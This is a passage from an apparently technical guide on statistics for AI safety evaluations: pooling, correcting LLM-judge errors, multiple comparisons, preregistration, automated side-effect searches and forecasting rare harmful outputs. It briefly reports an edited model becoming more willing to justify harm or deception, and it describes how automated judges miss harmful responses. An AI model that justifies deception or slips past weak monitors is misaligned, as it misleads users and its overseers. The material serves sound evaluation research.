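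NIST found that hierarchical models, when their assumptions fit the data, give similar average scores to simpler methods and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with a cluster bootstrap on an agent benchmark. The hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. However, strong pooling can make an estimate stable even when it is wrong.

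The HiBayES paper recommends treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is unsafe because a model with very few responses has a wide interval, which can easily contain the interval of a better-tested model. A lack of data could then count as evidence of equivalence. Choosing an equivalence margin in advance avoids this problem.

### When pooling hides a dangerous prompt

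Partial pooling, which Luettgau and colleagues present as a way to avoid overfitting, can make a dangerous prompt look harmless in a safety evaluation. Suppose earlier evaluations of ordinary prompts suggest that harmful response rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. The evaluator samples a new prompt five times and gets four harmful responses. The estimated rate is (1 + 4)/(100 + 5), or 4.8%, because the distribution counts as much as 100 earlier answers, one of them harmful. Even 40 harmful responses out of 50 would give an estimate of only 27%.

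The error comes from assuming that all prompts belong to one narrow population. A mixture model allows for two groups, such as 99% of prompts with rates that follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution and 1% with rates spread uniformly from 0 to 1. The evaluator uses a prompt's responses to calculate how likely it is to belong to each group, then averages the two groups' estimates of its rate, weighted by those probabilities.

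| Harmful responses out of 5 | Observed rate | One population | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.9% | 22% |
| 4 | 80% | 4.8% | 71% |

Under the mixture, a single harmful response is still probably due to chance, but the estimate for a clearly dangerous prompt no longer moves towards the average. A population distribution with heavier tails has a similar effect. Another option is to give each topic its own average, so that the estimate for a prompt about weapons moves towards those for other weapons prompts rather than recipe requests.

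The evaluator may have little evidence for the assumption that 1% of prompts are in the dangerous group. If the share is 0.1% instead, the estimate for a prompt with four harmful responses out of five stays at 71%, but the estimate for a prompt with two out of five falls from 22% to 6%. Prompts whose estimates depend this much on the assumption are most worth sampling again.

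## How do a judge's mistakes distort rare counts?

Taking more samples reduces random error but does not correct a judge's labelling errors. When harmful responses are rare, a judge that mislabels only 1% of the harmless ones can produce far more false alarms than there are harmful responses.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. Careful human review usually decides which responses count as harmful. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a model's true rate of harmful responses is 0.1%. In 100,000 responses, we would expect:

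| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

The judge flags 1.09% of responses, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of its flags are correct. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* gives a similar example, in which a language model searches news reports for an event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having happened. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, about ten in every eleven alerts are false.

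If the true rate doubles to 0.2%, the flagged rate rises only to 1.18%. Detecting this doubling with 80% power therefore takes about 222,000 responses per model, instead of the 23,500 needed with a perfect judge.

The judge's mistakes also make models A and B hard to tell apart. On average, the judge would report about ten severe responses from model A, all false positives, and 19 from model B. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.13, compared with 0.002 for the true counts.

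### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know the judge's sensitivity $\text{Se}$ and specificity $\text{Sp}$, we can work backwards from the flagged rate $f$ to the true rate $p$. Flags come from harmful responses that the judge catches and harmless ones that it mislabels, so

$$f = \text{Se}\,p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{f+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.001, the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges.

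In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled. Suppose they have 1,000 harmless responses, of which the judge flags ten on average. If it flags seven, the corrected rate is 0.44%, more than four times the true rate. If it flags eleven, the corrected rate is negative.

The variance of the corrected rate shows why. With $n$ judged responses, $m_0$ labelled harmless ones and $m_1$ labelled harmful ones, it is about

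$$\frac{1}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right].$$

Judging more responses shrinks only the first term. The second term comes from estimating specificity and hardly changes as the behaviour gets rarer. With 1,000 harmless labels, that term alone gives a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, three and a half times the true rate.

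Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the titles that models recommend exist in a catalogue. On one dataset, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, which makes them look plausible without making them more accurate.

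The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about 20% of the defects in a commercial AI agent's conversations. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

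Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a small random sample that the judge has also labelled. The evaluator then takes the judge's flagged rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the rate in the sample. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

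$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat f_{\text{large}} - \hat f_{\text{small}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the harmful rate according to people, and $\hat f_{\text{large}}$ and $\hat f_{\text{small}}$ are the judge's flagged rates in the large set and the sample. The method chooses the weight $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on people's votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. The intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost useless, at 76 to 96 points wide.

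Those win rates were near 50%, where a judge can help most. The table applies the papers' variance formulas to the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, assuming unlimited automated labels. A value of 1 means the variance is the same as it would be using only the human labels, without the judge.

| Method | True rate of 50% | True rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.25 | 12.6 |
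| PPI | 0.21 | 10.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.20 | 0.93 |

For the common behaviour, using the judge reduces the variance by at least three quarters. For the rare one, Rogan–Gladen and PPI are much worse than using human labels alone, and PPI++ is only 7% better. At a true rate of 0.1%, Rogan–Gladen would beat human labels alone only if this judge mislabelled fewer than about 0.07% of harmless responses, rather than the 1% it mislabels now.

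One advantage of Rogan–Gladen over PPI is that it remains valid when harmful responses are more common in the labelled set than in the evaluation, as Lee and colleagues show. An evaluator can therefore add harmful examples from elsewhere to estimate sensitivity. This assumes that the judge recognises the added examples as easily as the model's own harmful responses, and the extra examples don't reduce the uncertainty about specificity.

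### Certifying that a failure rate is low

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small human-labelled set and a large judge-labelled one to test whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerance $\alpha$. They first calculate the share of outputs the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly $\alpha$, which is $(1-\text{Sp})+(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\alpha$, where Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They then subtract a margin for random error, including error in the estimates of Se and Sp. The model passes if the share the judge actually flags is below the result.

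Suppose the tolerance is 0.2%, and the evaluator has 100,000 judged responses and human labels for 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful ones. The same judge would flag 1.18% of responses from a model exactly at the tolerance, and the lowered threshold is about 0.66%. A model that never produced a harmful response would usually fail, because the judge would flag about 1% of its responses. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 1.12% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the power lost by estimating the error rates. They warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

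People could certify the same model without the judge by labelling about 1,500 responses themselves. If they found no failures, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.2% on the failure rate.

### Checking the flags

The judge is more useful for deciding which responses people should read. The evaluator has people check every flagged response and a random sample of the unflagged ones, then combines the two groups:

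$$\hat p = f\,\hat p_{\text{flagged}} + (1-f)\,\hat p_{\text{unflagged}},$$

where $\hat p_{\text{flagged}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{unflagged}}$ are the shares that people find harmful in each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum, with groups based on a model's stated confidence.

In the example with 100,000 responses, people would read the 1,089 flagged responses and confirm 90 as harmful, so at least 0.09% of all responses are harmful. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged responses would probably contain no harmful ones, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the harmful rate in that group. The overall rate is then between 0.09% and about 0.19%. If people instead labelled 4,089 responses chosen at random from the full set, they would find about four harmful ones, and the 95% interval would run from 0.03% to 0.25%.

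Having people check the flagged responses also helps when comparing two models. If the judge has the same sensitivity for both, about 26,000 responses per model are enough to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, nearly as few as with a perfect judge. People would have to read only about 300 flagged responses from each model.

The sample of unflagged responses remains the weak point, because each harmful response found among the 3,000 represents about 33 in the full set. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people reviewed both flagged and unflagged transcripts, but it was difficult to reach the target of 100 confirmed violations, and the intervals for sensitivity were wide. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses a more elaborate method, in which a model's predictions guide the choice of what people label, but on one dataset of rare events its intervals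 missed the true value far too often.

### How judges can agree 98.85% of the time and still disagree

Broadwater and Broadwater scored 7,825 responses to StrongREJECT's harmful requests in two ways. One was their own yes/no safety label, and the other was the benchmark's official scoring guide, with any score above zero counted as harmful. The responses came from Qwen 2.5 7B with a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests. The two methods agreed on 98.85% of responses, but Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.387. Their published totals imply these counts:

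| | Harmful by StrongREJECT | Not harmful by StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful by safety label | 29 | 17 |
| Not harmful by safety label | 73 | 7,706 |

Nearly all the agreement is on harmless responses. Of the 119 responses that at least one method marked as harmful, both methods marked only 29. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the safety label even more often, 99.4% of the time.

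Kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two unrelated judges with the same flagged rates would reach. Here $p_e$ is already 98.12%, so the methods achieved only 0.73 of the remaining 1.88 percentage points. Without the safety prompt, harmful responses were more common. Agreement fell to 95.82%, but kappa rose to 0.634.

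Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is, so a low kappa does not prove that a judge is poor. Measured against the true labels, the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a kappa of 0.89 when half the responses are harmful and 0.15 when 0.1% are. The four counts are more informative than either summary. Even a high kappa between two automated methods would not show that they are right, and here GPT-4o-mini applied both.

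### Do a judge's errors cancel in a comparison?

Kaplan argues that comparing two versions of a model does not require a perfect judge, because biases that affect both versions equally cancel. This is true of a constant error in the score. If the judge scores every response half a point too high, both means rise by half a point and their difference stays the same.

For yes/no labels, the errors cancel only partly. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for models A and B, then

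$$f_B-f_A = (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)(p_B-p_A).$$

Subtracting two rates measured by the same judge cancels the constant added by false alarms, but the measured difference is smaller than the true one. It is 11% smaller with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 80% smaller with 20% sensitivity and perfect specificity. The ratio of the two rates can shrink far more. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% looks like an increase of 8%. Kaplan's classifier made no false alarms on 200 correct medical answers but caught only 77% of harmful answers. If that sensitivity applied to the models Kaplan tested, a measured harmful rate of 54% would mean a true rate of about 70%.

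Errors do not cancel when the judge is more accurate for one condition than for the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this false deficit to 33 points. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

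A small difference in the judge's false-alarm rate between two models can exceed the true rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose both models give harmful responses 0.1% of the time, but one refuses in more detail, and the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of that model's harmless responses and 1% of the other's. The judge then flags 1.59% and 1.09% of their responses overall, a false difference of 0.5 percentage points, which is five times either model's true rate.

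Kaplan supports the cancellation argument with a null test, in which two samples from the same model show no difference on average. But the judge has the same error rates for both samples, so this test cannot reveal errors that differ between model versions.

Fiedler recommends estimating $\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$ separately for each model. If the values clearly differ, the evaluator should not use one correction for both. But failing to find a difference does not justify a shared correction. On mathematics questions, the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models, yet its raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point gap between them, even though they were almost equally accurate.

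### Coarse and capped scores

A few wrong scores can change a tail measure far more than a mean. If the judge mistakenly gave ten of model A's 1,000 responses a score of 10, the mean would rise by about 0.09, but the average of the worst 1% of responses would jump from 2 to 10, the same as model B's.

A coarse scale can hide severe responses. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with a human rater on 200 responses from another benchmark, using three levels of harm. The rater put 86 responses in the most harmful level. The judge put only 14 of those there and 57 in the middle level, mainly because its label for a failure to refuse counted as the middle level, however harmful the response was. A count of the judge's most severe scores would therefore have missed 72 of the 86.

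Capped scores lose information when responses bunch together at either end of the scale. A cap at the harmful end gives bad and catastrophic responses the same score. This kind of cap also caused the false heavy tails in Zhou's tail-index study. At the harmless end, Kaplan found that 97% of the replies from a model trained on correct medical advice got the best possible score on a seven-point scale, so the seven-point judge added little to the yes/no classifier.

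## What changes when many behaviours are compared at once?

A judge can score the same responses for many behaviours. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, it used several dozen dimensions. Each comparison has its own chance of a false alarm, and these chances add up quickly. If two models behave identically and an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is

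$$1-0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

With 100 tests the chance is 99.4%, and the evaluator should expect about five false alarms.

### Two ways to count errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared. If an evaluator declares $R$ differences and $V$ of them are false, the two rates are

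$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = \operatorname{E}[V/R],$$

where $V/R$ counts as zero if the evaluator declares nothing.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced the false discovery rate because they thought the family-wise error rate was often stricter than necessary. The family-wise rate matters when a single mistake would make the whole conclusion wrong. For example, a regulator might block a release if the new model is worse on any one behaviour. The false discovery rate suits a developer who wants a list of behaviours to investigate and can accept a few false leads, as long as they don't take up most of the follow-up work.

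### Correcting ten p-values

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on ten behaviours and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034 and five above 0.2. Without a correction, five of the differences are significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction counts a result as significant only if its p-value is at most $0.05/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. The family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, is never more than the sum of the tests' individual chances of a false positive, so it is at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated.

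Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate the evaluator will accept. It keeps that difference and all those with smaller p-values.

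| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Bonferroni and Holm keep only the first difference, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three. If we declare every difference with a p-value up to 0.012, we expect at most 10 × 0.012 = 0.12 false positives, which is 4% of the three differences declared. Raising the cutoff to 0.021 adds a fourth difference, but we would then expect up to 0.21 false positives among the four, or 5.3%, which is just over the 5% limit.

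Benjamini and Hochberg applied their method to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's researchers had made 15 comparisons of patient outcomes and reported lower mortality with one treatment, based on an uncorrected p-value of 0.0095. Three of the 15 differences remain significant after Bonferroni correction, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method adds a fourth, mortality. In a simulation with 32 real differences of various sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of them and Benjamini–Hochberg detected 65%.

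Their proof assumes independent tests, but one judge's scores for related behaviours usually correlate. Statisticians have since shown that the method also works under many forms of positive correlation. A stricter version that works under any correlation would keep only one of the ten differences.

Another weakness is that including obvious differences makes it easier for doubtful ones to pass. If the smallest of ten p-values is 0.02, Benjamini–Hochberg may pass none of them. If the evaluator adds ten measures of writing style that all differ enormously, the same p-value ranks 11th of 20, its threshold becomes 0.0275, and it passes. The evaluator should therefore decide which behaviours to test together before seeing the results.

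### Shuffling all the behaviours together

*PERMUTOOLS* (Crosse, Foxe and Molholm, 2024) describes a permutation test that corrects for the number of behaviours while allowing for their correlations. The evaluator shuffles the model labels thousands of times, each time calculating the test statistic for every behaviour and recording only the largest. The corrected p-value for a behaviour is the share of shuffles in which the largest statistic was at least as big as that behaviour's statistic under the real labels. This controls the family-wise error rate because, as the brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a false positive occurs only if the largest statistic exceeds the threshold.

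The shuffle has to keep each response's scores together to preserve the correlations between behaviours. If 20 dimensions measure nearly the same thing, the method corrects for little more than one test, while Bonferroni still corrects for 20. The method gains little over Bonferroni when the behaviours are independent. Crosse and colleagues demonstrate it on 20 independent variables and get a corrected p-value of 0.0008 for the first one, where Bonferroni would have given about 0.0007.

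When behaviours have different scales or very different rates, the evaluator can record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest statistic.

### Why rare behaviours seldom pass

Severe responses are often too few for a difference between models to remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Suppose two models give the same number of responses, and all $k$ severe ones come from one model. The two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is then about $2 \times (1/2)^k$, the smallest possible for any split of $k$ severe responses.

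| Behaviours tested | Bonferroni threshold | Severe responses needed, all from one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 12 |

Model B's ten severe responses are therefore just enough to reach significance when 20 behaviours are tested. But if its true rate is 1%, another 1,000 responses would include ten or more severe ones only about 54% of the time, so the power is much lower than the 93% for a single behaviour. Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't help if only one behaviour differs, because its threshold for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's. The test also counts all responses above the cutoff equally, so ten insults and ten working instructions for a weapon give the same p-value.

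Ordinary corrections for multiple comparisons are stricter than necessary when counts are small. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) points out that exact tests on small counts already produce fewer false positives than their nominal level allows, and a correction that ignores this makes them even more conservative. Tarone's 1990 method, described in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017), leaves out behaviours that could never reach significance.

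Suppose that 14 of the 20 behaviours have at most five severe responses each, counting both models, and the other six have at least ten each. The 14 cannot get a p-value below 0.06, so the evaluator can divide the 5% by six instead of 20. This raises the threshold from 0.0025 to 0.0083, and a split of eleven severe responses to one, with a p-value of about 0.006, becomes significant. The choice of six is valid because the evaluator can make it from each behaviour's total, without knowing which model gave the severe responses. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) shows that the totals alone determine the smallest p-value the test can reach.

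### When one response is enough

Some decisions don't depend on whether two rates differ. If people confirm that a model gave working instructions for a weapon, that one response proves the model can give them, however many other behaviours the evaluator tested. One such response in 1,000 gives a 95% interval of 0.0025% to 0.56% for the rate. Even at the lower end, a million similar requests would produce about 25 such responses. If even one in real use would be unacceptable, the developer should act without waiting for more.

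A person has to verify the response first, since most of a judge's flags for a rare behaviour can be wrong. It also helps to define in advance which responses are bad enough to trigger action. Otherwise, someone who reads enough transcripts will find something alarming from any model.

A single severe response from the new model is not evidence that it is worse than the old one. If the new model gives one severe response and the old model gives none, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1. This matters if the developer is considering going back to the old model, which might respond the same way. To check, the developer can send the prompt to both models a few hundred times and compare the responses. That comparison should exclude the original response, because the developer chose the prompt after seeing it.

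### Unreported comparisons

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it includes every test that was run. Suppose an evaluator checks four measures, such as the mean, a high quantile and two exceedance rates, in each of five user groups and reports only the smallest of the 20 p-values. If there are no real differences, the chance of a false alarm is between 23% and 64%, depending on how strongly the four measures correlate, but a reader who sees only the reported result will think it is 5%.

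Selective reporting can also mislead when the differences are real. Model A is worse at a threshold of 2 and model B is worse at a threshold of 8, and both differences remain significant after correcting for two tests. An evaluator could therefore report whichever difference suits them, and only choosing the primary measure in advance protects against this.

AI experiments make this kind of search unusually easy. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that running another version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, while studies with human participants are expensive enough to discourage repeated attempts. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 versions of one experiment that varied the model, system prompt, treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending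 on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between models and prompts, so the results are not all noisy estimates of the same effect.

### Deciding the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data, as Zhou did in the tail-index study. Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the judge and its instructions, and the rules for refusals and unreadable responses. They also name the primary outcome, the test and the decision rule, and label every other analysis as exploratory. They must disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, because they may have chosen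 the final prompt for producing the expected result.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) argue in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that ordinary preregistration offers little protection when anyone can run the model beforehand. They propose committing to an analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two questions with known answers. One was what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they took to be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which was half the time.

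When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. In the preregistered test, seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on the new model. But the diet result may be largely due to chance. A false effect there meant that the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would do that about 31% of the time, so a chance result would disappear on the next model about 69% of the time. The protocol is still useful against chance findings, but the diet figure is weak evidence that the effects of a biased prompt don't carry over to the next model.

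An evaluator who needs to know about the current model can't wait for the next one, but can look for differences on one set of prompts and confirm them on another. If a search through 20 behaviours turns up three apparent differences, the confirmation needs a correction for only three tests, and seven severe responses, all from one model, are enough instead of ten. For rare behaviours, collecting new responses that target those three is better than splitting existing data in half, because seven severe responses in half the data correspond to about 14 in all of it.

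Official guidance covers only part of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to specify what they are measuring before they start and to document each change as they refine the protocol. But it mainly covers capability tests and leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

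### Searching for unexpected side effects

Evaluators looking for the side effects of a change to a model can't list every behaviour in advance. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated the search and used separate prompts to confirm the results.

Their method groups prompts by topic and collects responses from the original and the changed model. For each topic, GPT-5 takes about 20 responses from each model and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model, the judge, then takes the hypothesis and a response to a prompt that GPT-5 was not given. The judge is not told which model wrote the response, and it scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model. A one-sided Mann–Whitney test checks whether the original model's responses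 score higher, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at 5% across the hypotheses from each collection of prompts.

The first test used known differences. A Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, such as someone who wants power or follows Hinduism, was compared with the same model without the instruction. Each persona was run four times. In every run, at least one hypothesis from the 35 unrelated topics identified the persona, and on average 65% of the topics produced such a hypothesis. But nearly all the hypotheses passed the statistical test, including many that described only a related trait.

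They then studied three real changes to small Llama models: training a model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, editing ten facts, and making a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs.

| Change | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
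|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had changed a person's place of death to Tirana, Albania's capital. The model also became more willing to justify harm or deception. Its scores on a standard test of how strongly a model agrees with each statement changed by only about 0.015 on average. The model made to forget Harry Potter more often left sentences unfinished or completed them vaguely, even on unrelated subjects, but the effect was small.

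A hypothesis that passes the test helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. Many hypotheses combine several claims about tone and content, and the test checks them only together. The p-values for the questions about misconceptions may also be too small. There were only 817 questions, so Pope and colleagues collected 20 to 100 answers to each, but the Mann–Whitney test treats answers to the same question as independent.

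Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to rare harms. If the changed model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that 20 responses shown to GPT-5 will include no harmful ones, so GPT-5 will probably never suggest the right hypothesis. Even if it did, a rank test would probably miss the difference if the judge's scores for ordinary responses vary. The paper's planning formula implies that detecting the difference among 135 hypotheses would take about 237,000 scored responses per hypothesis, compared with the 120 to 400 used in the case studies.

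The results also depend on the judge, because controlling the false discovery rate doesn't correct for a judge's errors. For the edited model, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt collection passed with the main judge, a Qwen model, but 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano. All three judges found the most differences after the reasoning training and the fewest after the removal of Harry Potter.

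## Can a rate be estimated when direct sampling finds almost nothing?

Suppose the developer of model B cuts the model's rate of severe responses from 1% to 1 in 100,000. A new sample of 1,000 responses would have a 99% chance of containing no severe ones, and measuring the new rate to within 10% would take about 38 million responses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate very low rates without sampling until failures appear.

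*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of the problem: estimating the probability that a random input makes a model choose one particular token. Wu and Hilton used three small models, always took the most likely token, and built the inputs from tokens drawn independently at random. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, with about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the target tokens even once.

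The best methods searched for inputs that triggered the token, then corrected their estimates for having searched. Another method, which needed no triggering input, recorded the model's internal state just before it chose the token, split each state into two parts, and recombined parts from different runs as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate than searching but better than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because a search can fail completely. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

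Later work deals with whole responses. Some methods estimate a probability across prompts and others estimate the rate for one fixed prompt, so their results are not interchangeable.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test queries to forecast the highest rate at which any single query in a much larger set produces a behaviour. Suppose the highest rate is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Among 100,000 queries it will probably be higher, and the method estimates how much higher.

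It first converts each query's rate $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

using natural logarithms. Rates of one in a million, 1% and 50% have scores of about −2.6, −1.5 and 0.4. The score can take any value, so a straight line can extend as far as the forecast requires and still convert back to a rate between 0 and 1.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that this share shrinks exponentially among the highest scores, so that

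$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

This is the same as assuming a tail index of zero on the $\psi$ scale. The paper's argument for this assumption is partly an analogy with how training reduces a model's prediction error.

If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, and substituting this into the line gives

$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

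The paper prints $\log n - b$ in the last step, which does not follow from the line before it. Converting the score back to a rate $p_n$ gives

$$-\log p_n = e^{-Q(n)} = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\log p_n$ by the same proportion. In the example, it falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, between 100 and 1,000 queries. Continuing the line gives:

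| Queries | Highest per-prompt rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast a lot. If the line passed through 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18%.

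### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. In most tests, the behaviour was producing one fixed sentence containing harmful information. They chose this because the exact rate for a fixed sentence can be calculated from the tested model's token probabilities, without repeated sampling. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to the values of $-\log p$ for all the test queries.

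The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest rate 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The log-normal fit probably does worse because most of its data come from ordinary queries, which contain little information about the riskiest ones.

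Even so, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for the log-normal fit. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one power of ten, the others must have missed by more than three on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

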